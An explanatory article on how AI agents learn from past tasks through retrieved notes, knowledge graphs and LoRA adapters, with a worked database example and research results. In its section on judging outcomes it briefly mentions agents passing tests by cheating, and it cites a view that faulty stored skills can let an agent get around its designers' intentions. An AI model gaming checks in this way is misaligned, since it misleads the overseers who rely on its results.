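# How AI agents learn from past successes and failures: retrieval, knowledge graphs and LoRA fine-tuning

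## What an agent keeps when a task ends

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and reading the results until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and answer questions about their own data. Much of this work involves the same files and odd conventions week after week. A new employee would soon stop making mistakes with them, but by default an agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can keep making the same mistakes.

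An ordinary agent keeps nothing when a task ends. The three main ways to change that are retrieving stored text, querying a knowledge graph, and training a small addition to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

### How an agent works through a task

The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else, including supplying the model's prompt, tools and any stored notes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents are built around the same loop.

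Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a database of product reviews how many electronics reviews come from verified purchases. The harness combines its fixed instructions, a list of tools and the question into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in this case a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. If the model requests a query, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model returns an answer.

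The model doesn't remember its previous steps, so the harness sends it the full transcript each time. The total text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that adds one page per step has sent 55 pages by step ten. The server can reuse much of its earlier computation, because each prompt begins with the previous one word for word. But the transcript still has to fit into the context window, which is the limit on how much text a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window.

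The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write it as a sequence of observations and actions, $(o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T)$. Anyone who wants to learn from it also needs the outcome: whether the answer was right. The same survey gives a compact formula for how an agent picks its next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

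The agent draws action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the weights $\theta$, the fixed instructions $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and any content $m_t$ it has retrieved from a memory store.

When one task ends and another begins, the model's weights are unchanged, because they were set in training and ordinary use does not alter them. Such a model is called frozen. The instructions are also the same. The harness has cleared the context window, and $m_t$ is empty unless someone has built a memory store. Without one, every term on the right-hand side is what it would have been if the first task had never happened, so the agent is just as likely to make the same mistake again.

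The trajectory may well survive as a file. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log of everything that happened in a session, kept outside the context window so that a new harness can resume the work after a crash. But a log doesn't change how the agent behaves unless a later prompt draws on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that memory supports learning only if the agent later uses what it stored and acts better as a result.

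### Learning that outlasts the session

Suppose the agent looks up the price of a cheap cable, finds the number 1999, and works out that the column must hold cents. Its next query divides by 100. This is a kind of learning, usually called in-context learning, but the lesson exists only in the context window and disappears with it.

When a long session's transcript approaches the context limit, the harness can compact it, or replace it with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary that became the new starting point. Codex now compacts automatically past a set length. Anthropic warns that choices about what to keep can be irreversible, and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. For example, a summary that keeps "fixed the price query" but drops the word "cents" has lost the lesson. Even a perfect summary only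 extends the current session and doesn't carry anything into the next one.

Commercial products already offer some learning that lasts from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a model a directory of files that persist between conversations, with instructions to read the directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context may be lost at any moment. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window but carries knowledge over through instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes after users correct it.

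Whether an instruction file counts as the agent's learning is debatable. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that an update come from the agent's own experience, that it have a lasting effect on how the agent acts, and that the system do some exploring or learning on its own initiative. The notes come much closer to this than the file does, because a person noticed the mistake and wrote the rule in the file, although the agent benefits either way. The survey applies its criteria loosely, since learning without human help is still more an aspiration than the norm.

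An agent can also keep its whole context after a task ends, because the harness determines where a session ends. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of related tasks, and one method that never emptied the context between tasks outperformed the dedicated memory systems overall. This can work for a few dozen questions, but over months of use the transcript will outgrow any context window. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that performance can drop sharply well before the window is full.

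### Where a lesson can stay

The simplest way to store a lesson is in a text file or database outside the model. Before a new task, the harness searches for relevant notes and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model's weights do not change.

A knowledge graph is also stored outside the model, but it breaks a lesson into entities and labelled relations. For example, the relation "stores prices in" could link the entities "Electronics" and "whole cents". The agent can then retrieve everything connected to Electronics, whereas a text search might miss the right paragraph.

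The remaining place to store experience is the model's weights. Engineers can train a LoRA adapter on past experience. The adapter is a small set of matrices whose effect is added to that of the original weights, which stay fixed. The agent then has nothing to look up, but nobody can identify the specific number that holds a lesson. Training on new material can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

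*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* classifies both text notes and graphs as external memory, because people can inspect, revise and delete individual entries in either. On that view, the main distinction is between external memory and the model's weights.

### Facts, events and skills

Researchers usually distinguish semantic memory (facts), episodic memory (records of events) and procedural memory (skills). For the database agent, a fact would be that electronics prices are in whole cents. An event would be that it reported an average price a hundred times too high on question 3. A skill would be a routine for checking the unit of any price column before adding it up, written in words or as a short program. The agent could store any of these in a text file, in a graph or, through training, in the model's weights.

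An item's category depends more on how the agent uses it than on its wording. For example, "electronics prices are in cents" is a fact when the agent uses it to interpret a number, but part of a procedure when the agent treats it as an instruction to divide by 100.

Events, facts and skills also fail in different ways. An event keeps the circumstances in which something happened, along with a lot of irrelevant detail. A fact is short and easy to reuse, but it may have lost the date and conditions that made it true. A skill relies on assumptions about the tools and data it was made for. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) considers new skills the riskiest of the three to write, because a faulty one can introduce bugs or let an agent get around its designers' intentions.

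How long each should last is less settled. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while an event should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting habit. This would keep a memory store tidy, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* treats events as the evidence for later correction, and says existing systems often keep a claim and lose the episodes behind it. If the record of question 3 has faded, the agent can no longer tell when it learned the rule about cents, or from which column. Since the database may change, that seems a good reason to let events fade slowly.

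The idea is much older than language models. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* credits the threefold division to the psychologist Endel Tulving. Earlier AI programs that imitated human thought used similar divisions. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) cites Soar, which separated procedures from declarative knowledge, and the production rules of ACT-R. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) found procedural memory, semantic memory or both in almost every system of this type. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* then applied the scheme to agents built on language models. Another source is research on lifelong learning, which since the late 1980s has studied how a neural network can learn new material without losing the old.

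### An unfamiliar database

One of the tasks Asawa and colleagues built is a small example of all this. An agent has to answer 40 questions, one after another, about a database it has never seen. The database has ten tables of Amazon products and reviews, grouped into Office Products, Electronics and Musical Instruments. For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer after $q$ queries scores $1 - q/15$, and a wrong one scores zero.

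The agent gets no description of the database, which the designers deliberately made awkward. The Electronics reviews are in a table called `g2_reviews`. The column `vrf` marks verified purchases, `prc` is the price and `ts` is the time of a review. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while the other two product groups use dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and Musical Instruments has no table of categories, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. The database also contains decoys, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of Office Products.

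At question 1 the agent has to find all this out by trial and error. By question 10 it should remember most of it: which group goes with which tables, what the abbreviations stand for, which prices are in cents, which tables do not exist and which columns to ignore. It has little reason to remember the answers themselves, because a fact such as the number of verified purchases in Electronics (18,743) rarely helps with another question.

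The scores show roughly how much these lessons help. An agent that already knows about `g2_reviews` and `vrf` can answer the question about verified purchases with a single query and score 0.93. An agent without that knowledge needs two or three queries and scores 0.87 or 0.80. Memory therefore adds about a tenth of a point on an easy question. Getting the unit of a price wrong loses the entire point, so a false lesson can lower the score far more than a true one raises it.

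After question 20, the database changes. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), which uses the same task, notes that this migration is unannounced. The agent has to notice it from the query results and then decide which of its lessons still hold.

| Lesson from questions 1–20 | What the migration does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has its own tables | Leaves the grouping as it was | Keep the lesson |
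| Office and music prices are in dollars | Leaves these prices alone | Keep the lesson |
| `prc` holds the Electronics price, in cents | Adds `prc_v2` with updated prices and leaves `prc` in place | Stop using `prc` for current prices, and check the unit of `prc_v2` |
| `vrf` marks verified purchases | Adds a text column, `verified_status`, to the Office reviews but fills only 70% of rows | Avoid relying on the new column alone |
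| `ts` gives the time of a music review | Adds separate year and month columns and blanks 30% of the old values | Read dates from the new columns |
| Music attributes have their own table | Adds "_legacy" to the table's name, drops some rows and brings in a new table | Switch to the new table |

Always trusting the newest information fails on this list because the new `verified_status` column is less complete than what came before. Forgetting everything at question 21 is no better, because it discards lessons that still hold.

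Most of the changes are also hard to spot. If a table has been renamed, a query that uses the old name fails, and the error reveals the change. But a query on `prc` still runs and returns a plausible but outdated number, and a count by `ts` misses nearly a third of the music reviews without raising an error. Luo and colleagues describe this as a general problem with outdated knowledge, which often fails without any visible sign and still looks relevant to the question.

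The old lesson about prices is partly true. The column `prc` still holds whole cents, but it no longer holds the current price. An agent that wrote down "`prc` is the Electronics price, in cents" combined the two claims, and must separate them to correct the one about the price and keep the one about cents.

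## Turning a finished task into a lesson

When the database agent finishes question 3, the harness has a log of its queries, their results and its final answer. Before that log can help with question 4, a person or a program has to judge whether the answer was right, work out which step made it right or wrong, write down a lesson and decide whether to keep it. In most systems, a language model does nearly all of this, and it is often the same model that attempted the task. An early mistake in this process can therefore leave the agent relying on a false lesson.

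### Judging the outcome

The judgement can come from an automatic test, a reward from the environment, a user's correction or the model's own verdict.

Tests take few resources to run and give consistent results, but they cover only what their author thought of. The simplest test for the database agent is whether its query runs. `SELECT AVG(prc)` runs but returns an average a hundred times too high. An agent can also pass a test by cheating, and the cheat then goes into memory as a success.

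An environment reward is a score that comes from the task itself, such as points in a game. It usually reflects the real goal better than a test does, but it is a single score for the whole attempt. The database agent scores zero for a wrong answer whether it mistook the unit, joined the wrong tables or used a decoy column. Seeing the correct answer gives the agent far more information. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), describes a version of the database task in which the agent sees the right answer after each question. If that answer is exactly a hundredth of the agent's own, the agent probably mistook the unit.

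Users know things that no test covers, for example that "price" in their company means the price before tax. But they correct only the mistakes they notice, and an agent can easily take their silence for approval. The agent may also store a correction as a permanent rule when the user meant it for a single report.

The model's own verdict is always available but is the least reliable of the four. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether an agent had completed tasks on a simulated shopping site, without showing it the correct outcomes. Gemini was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true verdicts. The agent learned about equally well from judges that were 70% and 90% accurate, and best from a perfect judge.

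That is reassuring only up to a point. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a real judge may make the same error repeatedly. A model that fails to recognize that prices are in cents will approve every answer that makes the same mistake.

How much an agent needs correct answers to learn from depends on what else it can see. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) tested ACE, a method of learning from experience, on two kinds of work. In AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, practice raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 with correct answers and to 57.2 without them. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types. Its accuracy was 70.7% without ACE and 76.7% when it learned from correct answers as it went along. When it used ACE without correct answers, accuracy was 67.3%, lower than with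 no learning at all.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the feedback. Faulty code often produces an error, whereas a wrong label looks like a right one. The database agent gets an error when it uses a wrong table name, but not when it uses a wrong unit.

### Finding the cause

Credit assignment means deciding which action deserves the credit or blame for a result. It is hard even in a short log. On question 3, the agent chose the right table and column and wrote correct SQL. Its mistake was not checking the unit, which is hard to find because the log has no line for a skipped step.

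The usual method is to have a model read the whole trajectory and explain what happened. This is quick, but the explanation may be false. If the only feedback is that the answer was wrong, the model may well attribute the error to the `g2_reviews` table and write a note to avoid it, even though that table contains the Electronics reviews.

Comparing several attempts at the same task gives better evidence of what caused a success or failure than looking at one attempt. If two attempts differ only in that one divides by 100, and only that one succeeds, the cause is fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues tested a variant of their system in which the agent attempts each task five times and a model compares the results before writing lessons. On the shopping site, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, but each task took about five times as much work.

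### Why the final result is a poor guide

Suppose the agent reaches a correct answer on its fourteenth query, after a string of errors. The attempt scores 0.07, but a system that records only right and wrong will store it as a success and may offer it as an example for later questions. If the agent instead does everything correctly until it forgets to divide by 100, the same system will store the whole attempt as a failure.

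Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, try to fix this by scoring the process along with the result. Their trajectory quality loss, which is better when lower, is

$$L(\tau) = (1 - y) + (1 - PQ(\tau))$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $PQ$ is the quality of the process:

$$PQ(\tau) = \exp\big(-\ell - (1 - v) - r - e\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for length, which is 0 for an attempt of average length or less and 1 for the longest attempt at that task. The term $v$ is the share of valid actions, and $r$ measures how much of the attempt the agent spent repeating itself. The term $e$ penalises early errors. It equals $1 - t/T$ if the first error comes at step $t$ of $T$, and 0 if there are no errors.

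An agent might attempt the same database question three times. The first attempt gets the right answer in four clean steps, so its loss is 0. The second also gets the right answer but takes ten steps, including two invalid queries, the first at step 2. For this attempt $\ell = 1$, $v = 0.8$, $r = 0$ and $e = 0.8$, which gives $PQ = \exp(-2) \approx 0.14$ and a loss of about 0.86. The third takes four clean steps and then reports cents as dollars, so its loss is 1. The messy success therefore has nearly as high a loss as the clean failure, whereas judging by outcome alone would rate the two successes equally and far above the failure.

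The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which counts an action as an error only if it is invalid, has no effect or repeats earlier actions. Reporting cents as dollars is none of these, so the attempt that made this mistake gets a perfect process score. The formula detects wasted effort well but misses silent errors, which are more dangerous in this database.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also use the loss to assign credit to the lessons themselves. During practice, the agent attempts each task several times with stored lessons and several times without. If it does equally well both ways, the lessons deserve little credit, even if every attempt succeeded. Each lesson has a utility score $u$, which the system updates after use:

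$$u \leftarrow (1 - \beta)u + \beta A$$

The advantage $A$ is how much lower the loss was with the lessons than without them, and $\beta$ sets how fast the score changes. The agent then favours lessons with high scores in later tasks.

The researchers tested the system on benchmarks including ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On chores similar to the practice ones, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 68.57% of the time with no stored experience and 96.19% with the full system. To isolate the effect of the quality signal, they first removed a component that shows the agent whole past trajectories, which lowered the score to 91.43%. Replacing the quality loss with plain success or failure then lowered it to 78.81%.

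With this model, utility scores based on outcomes alone led to a lower result (78.81%) than ignoring the scores and picking lessons purely by how similar their text was to the task (84.76%). The authors suggest this happened because the agent succeeded so often that almost every lesson looked good. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-Flash, outcome-based scores helped slightly, raising the result from 75.95% to 76.90%.

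All this requires an environment where the agent can repeat a task under the same conditions. That is easy in a simulated kitchen, or when the agent only reads from a database to answer a question. It is much harder when the task is to send a customer an email.

### Four forms of the same lesson

Once the system has settled on a cause, it can record the lesson in very different forms.

| Form | What the agent keeps from question 3 |
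|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The question, every query and its result, the answer given and the correct answer |
| Written reflection | "My average Electronics price was a hundred times too high because `prc` is in whole cents. I should have looked at a few rows before averaging." |
| General rule | "Check the unit of a price column before calculating with it." |
| Runnable program | `def electronics_dollars(prc): return prc / 100` |

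Storing the raw trajectory loses nothing, but the agent has to work out the lesson again each time it reads the log. Kumar (2026) argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that this is worthwhile, because a system that compresses its logs only after it receives a question can keep what is relevant to that question. Kumar reports that agents searching their own logs beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that stronger models benefit more.

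theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, came to the opposite view after building a company's product around stored transcripts. Searching old sessions brought no benefit on software tasks, provided the agents had other sources of context. The two findings may be compatible. In software the finished code already records most of what mattered in a session, whereas nothing in the database records that `prc` is in cents, so the agent's log may be the only place where that fact appears.

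Written reflections became popular with Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again. This is useful for a second try, but the agent may never see the same task again. ExpeL (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares successes and failures across a set of practice tasks and draws rules from them that the agent can apply to new ones. Neither method changes the model's weights.

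One problem with rules is deciding how general to make them. "Check the unit of a price column" applies to any database, but following it may take an extra query, which lowers the score by a fifteenth of a point. "Electronics prices in `prc` are in whole cents" avoids that query but is useless elsewhere. An agent probably needs both, because the specific rule is faster and the general one still applies if the database changes.

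Models tend to write lessons that are too general. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this brevity bias, and cite work in which methods for improving a prompt repeatedly produced correct but unhelpful instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

A program is the most precise of the four forms. The agent no longer has to remember to divide, and the harness can run the function on old questions before storing it, which it cannot do with advice. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that on Continual-ARC, a benchmark of recurring puzzles, agents saved no effort by storing general advice but did when told to keep one program per puzzle. But a program applies its assumptions without stating them. After the migration, `electronics_dollars` will divide any number from `prc_v2` by 100, whether or not the new column is in cents.

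### What failures add

Ouyang and colleagues designed ReasoningBank to learn from both successes and failures, whereas many earlier systems stored only successes for the agent to copy. After each task, a model judges the attempt and extracts several short items from it. These are strategies worth repeating if the attempt succeeded, or pitfalls and ways to avoid them if it failed. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content, and leaves out details that matter only to that task.

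The system adds new items to the store without merging or deleting any. When a new task arrives, the system compares its embedding with those of past tasks. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. The system then adds the items from the most similar past tasks to the agent's instructions.

On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. With Gemini, the average number of steps also fell from 9.7 to 8.3. Gemini improved less on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, going from 34.2% to 38.8%.

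Ouyang and colleagues measured what the failures contributed with an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much it matters. On the shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both. Lessons from successes therefore added 7.5 points, and lessons from failures added another 3.2, or about six of the site's 187 tasks. This is encouraging but limited evidence.

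The same experiment suggests that the form of the lesson matters. Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, gained only about a point when the researchers added failures, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%. This makes sense if an agent treats what it retrieves as an example to follow, since a failed attempt is a bad example even when a useful warning can be drawn from it.

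More recent results for ReasoningBank are weaker. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method. It raised the average success rate across their benchmarks from 58.20% to 59.65% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 57.27% to 62.18% with Qwen3.5-Flash. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, both models did slightly worse with it than with no memory. The researchers had less reason to tune ReasoningBank than their own method, but the drop on WebShop still suggests that lessons can hurt performance.

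This doesn't mean that an agent should record only its failures. The ablation compared successes alone with successes and failures together, but didn't test failures alone. In the database task, a record of only failures would have large gaps. If the agent correctly guesses at question 1 that `vrf` marks verified purchases, it has no failure to record and will have to check the guess again at the next question about purchases. The gaps should grow as models improve, because stronger models make fewer mistakes.

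Anthropic's experiments on the same task show how much fuller notes can help. Each question started a new session, and only the agent's files carried over. According to Park, notes raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. An agent that answered every question correctly with a single query would score 0.93, so the notes closed about two thirds of the gap between Opus's original score and that mark. The benefit varied with the model and its instructions, and unverified guesses in the notes harmed later work.

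### Editing the notes without rewriting them

After a few dozen questions the agent has a long file of lessons, some of which overlap. The model can tidy the file by rewriting it after each task, but a rewrite can shorten the notes so much that accuracy falls. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who call this context collapse, observed it when they tested an earlier method called Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent had achieved with no notes.

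The damage can also be subtler. In a test reported in *Useful memories become faulty*, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in a set without memory, but only 54% of the same problems after it had turned their correct solutions into general lessons. Since the solutions were correct, the rewriting must have caused the drop. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, scores rose over about the first 20 updates to the notes and then fell, eventually below the agent's score without notes.

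ACE avoids wholesale rewriting by treating the notes as a playbook of separate items. It divides the work into three roles, which the same model can play in turn:

1. The Generator attempts the task, and marks which items in the playbook helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons from what worked and what didn't, revising them over several rounds if necessary.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items.

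Ordinary code, not a language model, then merges these items into the playbook. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it has been helpful and harmful. The code adds new items at the end, updates old ones in place and uses embeddings to find and remove duplicates. It leaves everything else unchanged, so a bad update can damage one item but cannot wipe out the playbook.

Keeping a lesson's claims as separate items helps when only some of them become outdated, as with the `prc` lesson after the migration, because the agent can correct one claim without changing the other. The counters may help the agent notice the problem, but only if something reveals that its answers have become wrong. An outdated price that nobody questions could add to the "helpful" count.

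The approach seems to work, judging by scores on AppWorld. When the agent learned during the test itself, without seeing correct answers, ACE averaged 56.1 and Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9. ACE averaged 59.5 when it had also practised on separate tasks beforehand.

Most of the 17-point gain in the version that learned only from practice tasks came from its basic design of accumulating itemised notes. In an ablation that removed both the separate Reflector and the repeated passes over the practice tasks, the average still rose from 42.4 to 55.1. Restoring the Reflector raised it to 56.8, and restoring the repeated passes as well raised it to 59.4.

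Small edits also take less time and money than rewriting. On FiNER, ACE took about an hour and a half to work through the data and cost $2.90, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. The playbook is long, and every later prompt has to include it, but reusing earlier computation cut the cost of input by 82.6% in one test with GPT-5.1.

Not every task needs a long playbook. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle for which a single reusable rule may be enough. A detailed playbook is more useful for work on the database, which has ten tables and inconsistent conventions.

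### Deciding what to keep

Anthropic points out that an agent has to choose what to remember before it knows what it will need. Some agents respond by saving almost everything. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with the game Pokémon Red, in which an older model wrote 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see.

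*i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* describes another Anthropic post that makes a similar comparison with different counts. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was stuck in the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and 10 files sorted into directories. One file contained lessons from its own failures.

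The models also differ in ability, so shorter notes may not explain the better play. A stronger model would probably get further with any notes, or none. Slow progress may even have led to the longer notes, since a model stuck in one town has more time to write about details like caterpillars. A fairer test would give both sets of notes to the same model and compare how far it gets with each.

Lorica recommends storing what is hard to rediscover, which is sensible for a player who can look at the screen without penalty. The database agent loses points every time it looks, so even easily found information can be worth storing. It can get a list of table names with one query, which takes a fifteenth of a point off its score. If it would otherwise need that query for each of the 37 questions after question 3, a one-line note saves about 2.5 points in total. A note of a single answer saves nothing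 if the question never comes up again. The value of a note depends on the points lost by looking something up, multiplied by how often the agent will need it.

The agent should also record how it knows each thing. "`prc` is in cents, confirmed by the correct answer to question 3" deserves more trust than "`prc` seems to be in cents", and a reviewer can later check it against the log. Otherwise, the agent may mistake a guess from question 2 for an established fact by question 20.

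When it is hard to predict whether a lesson will be useful, the system can store it provisionally and track whether it helps. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study in which deleting experiences that had repeatedly been of little use improved agents' performance more than the other deletion methods did. However, this approach may delete a lesson that is useful but rarely needed. For example, the agent may need to know that Musical Instruments has no table of categories for only two questions in 40, but the note will save it a failed query both times.

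## Retrieving past experience as text

By question 12 the database agent may have a dozen notes, and after months of real work it could have thousands. The harness can't put them all in every prompt, so most systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to pick the entries most similar to the new task.

### From stored text to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. Their system answered factual questions with the help of Wikipedia:

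1. The researchers cut every article into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turned each passage into an embedding, which went into an index.
3. When a question arrived, another encoder turned it into an embedding of the same length.
4. The system searched the index for the K passages whose embeddings best matched the question's. This is top-K search.
5. A language model read the question together with those passages and wrote the answer.

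In step 5 the model read one passage at a time, and the system then combined the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}K} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $z$ a passage. Each passage is weighted by $p(z \mid x)$, which is higher when the passage matches the question better. Agents today normally paste all K entries into one prompt, which is simpler.

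On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, using a model with 400 million parameters to write the answers. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 34.5%.

They also tried replacing embeddings with an older method that counts shared words. It did much worse on Natural Questions but slightly better at checking factual claims, probably because the claims are full of names. A database agent's notes are also full of names, such as `g2_reviews`, so its harness might benefit from using both search methods.

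An agent's log needs more preparation than an encyclopedia article because it mixes queries, result tables and messages. The harness first has to serialise the log (write it out as plain text). Splitting that text every 100 words could separate a query from its result, or a mistake from its correction, so systems for agents usually store a whole attempt, or the lesson from it, as one entry.

Wikipedia search compares the question with the content of each passage, while an agent's harness more often compares the new task with old tasks, as ReasoningBank does, and returns whatever the agent kept from those that match. This helps when a lesson, such as "divide by 100", shares few words with the next question it applies to.

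Lewis and colleagues distinguished their method, which retrieves evidence, from earlier methods that find a similar past example and edit its answer. An agent that retrieves its own attempts is mostly reusing examples. This is riskier than looking up facts in an encyclopedia, because the old attempt may have been wrong and the new attempt may be stored for later use, along with any error it copied.

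### Why the closest note can be the wrong one

Suppose question 12 asks for the average price of electronics with more than 100 verified reviews. The store contains three notes:

- **The music note** comes from a question about the average price of musical instruments with more than 100 verified reviews. It records that the prices are in dollars and need no conversion.
- **The cents note** comes from question 3, about the average Electronics price. It records that the prices are in whole cents.
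- **The dates note** comes from a question about reviews per year, and records which column holds the time of a review.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the new question is (0.8, 0.6), the music note is (0.6, 0.8), the cents note is (1, 0) and the dates note is (0, 1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Because each vector here has length 1, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives that cosine. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way.

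- Music: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Cents: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- Dates: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

If K is 1, the agent gets only the music note. That note's question is worded almost exactly like the new one, but its advice would make the answer a hundred times too high. If K is 2, the agent also gets the cents note, but has to work out which of the two applies.

Now suppose the harness has tracked how well the agent did after reading each note, and has scored the music note 0.2 for usefulness and the cents note 0.9. Ranking by usefulness reverses their order, so the agent sees the cents note first.

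*Beyond Experience Retrieval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about retrieval in general: an entry can be close in meaning and still lack the one constraint or check that decides the answer. But retrieval can't rely on usefulness alone, because a note that has helped with every question about prices would then turn up for questions about dates.

### MemRL: learning which notes help

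Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use both measures. Each entry in their system has three parts: the embedding of the original task, a summary of the experience, and a learned value $Q$. Retrieval starts with a filter, which keeps only the most similar entries above a set threshold. If nothing passes, the agent works without notes. The system then ranks the remaining candidates by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{s} + \lambda\,\hat{Q}$$

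where $s$ is similarity and $\lambda$ sets the balance, normally 0.5. The hats mean that the system first converts each number to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average of the candidates. If the dates note has a usefulness of 0.5, the example comes out like this:

| Note | Similarity | Usefulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
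| Cents | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Dates | 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The cents note has the highest score by a clear margin. Without the dates note, the other two would tie, because the z-scores of two different numbers are always 1 and −1.

After each task, the system updates the value of every entry that it put in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

The reward $r$ is high for success and low for failure. Because $\alpha$ is 0.3, each outcome moves the value 30% of the way towards the reward. A new entry starts at 0, and three successes with a reward of 1 raise its value to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66.

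The weakness is that every entry in a prompt gets the same reward. If the agent reads both the music note and the cents note and answers correctly, the music note's value rises from 0.2 to 0.44, even though it was only a distraction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using methods from game theory to divide the credit among entries.

They also prove that a value settles around the true average reward, provided the model and the mix of tasks stay the same. The value can still vary a good deal. For a note after which the agent succeeds half the time, their formula allows a standard deviation of about 0.2 around 0.5. A database that changes after question 20 breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same.

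Even so, the values were informative. Tasks that used entries from the lowest band of values succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the highest band. About 12% of the entries in the highest band came from failed attempts, so a good warning can have as high a value as a good example.

To see whether the experience carried over to new tasks, the researchers let the agents build up a store, froze it and tested them on tasks they had not seen. These are the success rates, in per cent:

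| Tasks | No memory | Similarity only | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 83.6 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Databases | 84.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| Operating systems | 67.3 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| Writing code (BigCodeBench) | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Average | 70.9 | 76.5 | 79.4 |

Retrieving similar experience produced about two thirds of the average gain, and the learned values added the rest. On code, however, retrieving by similarity alone did slightly worse than using no memory.

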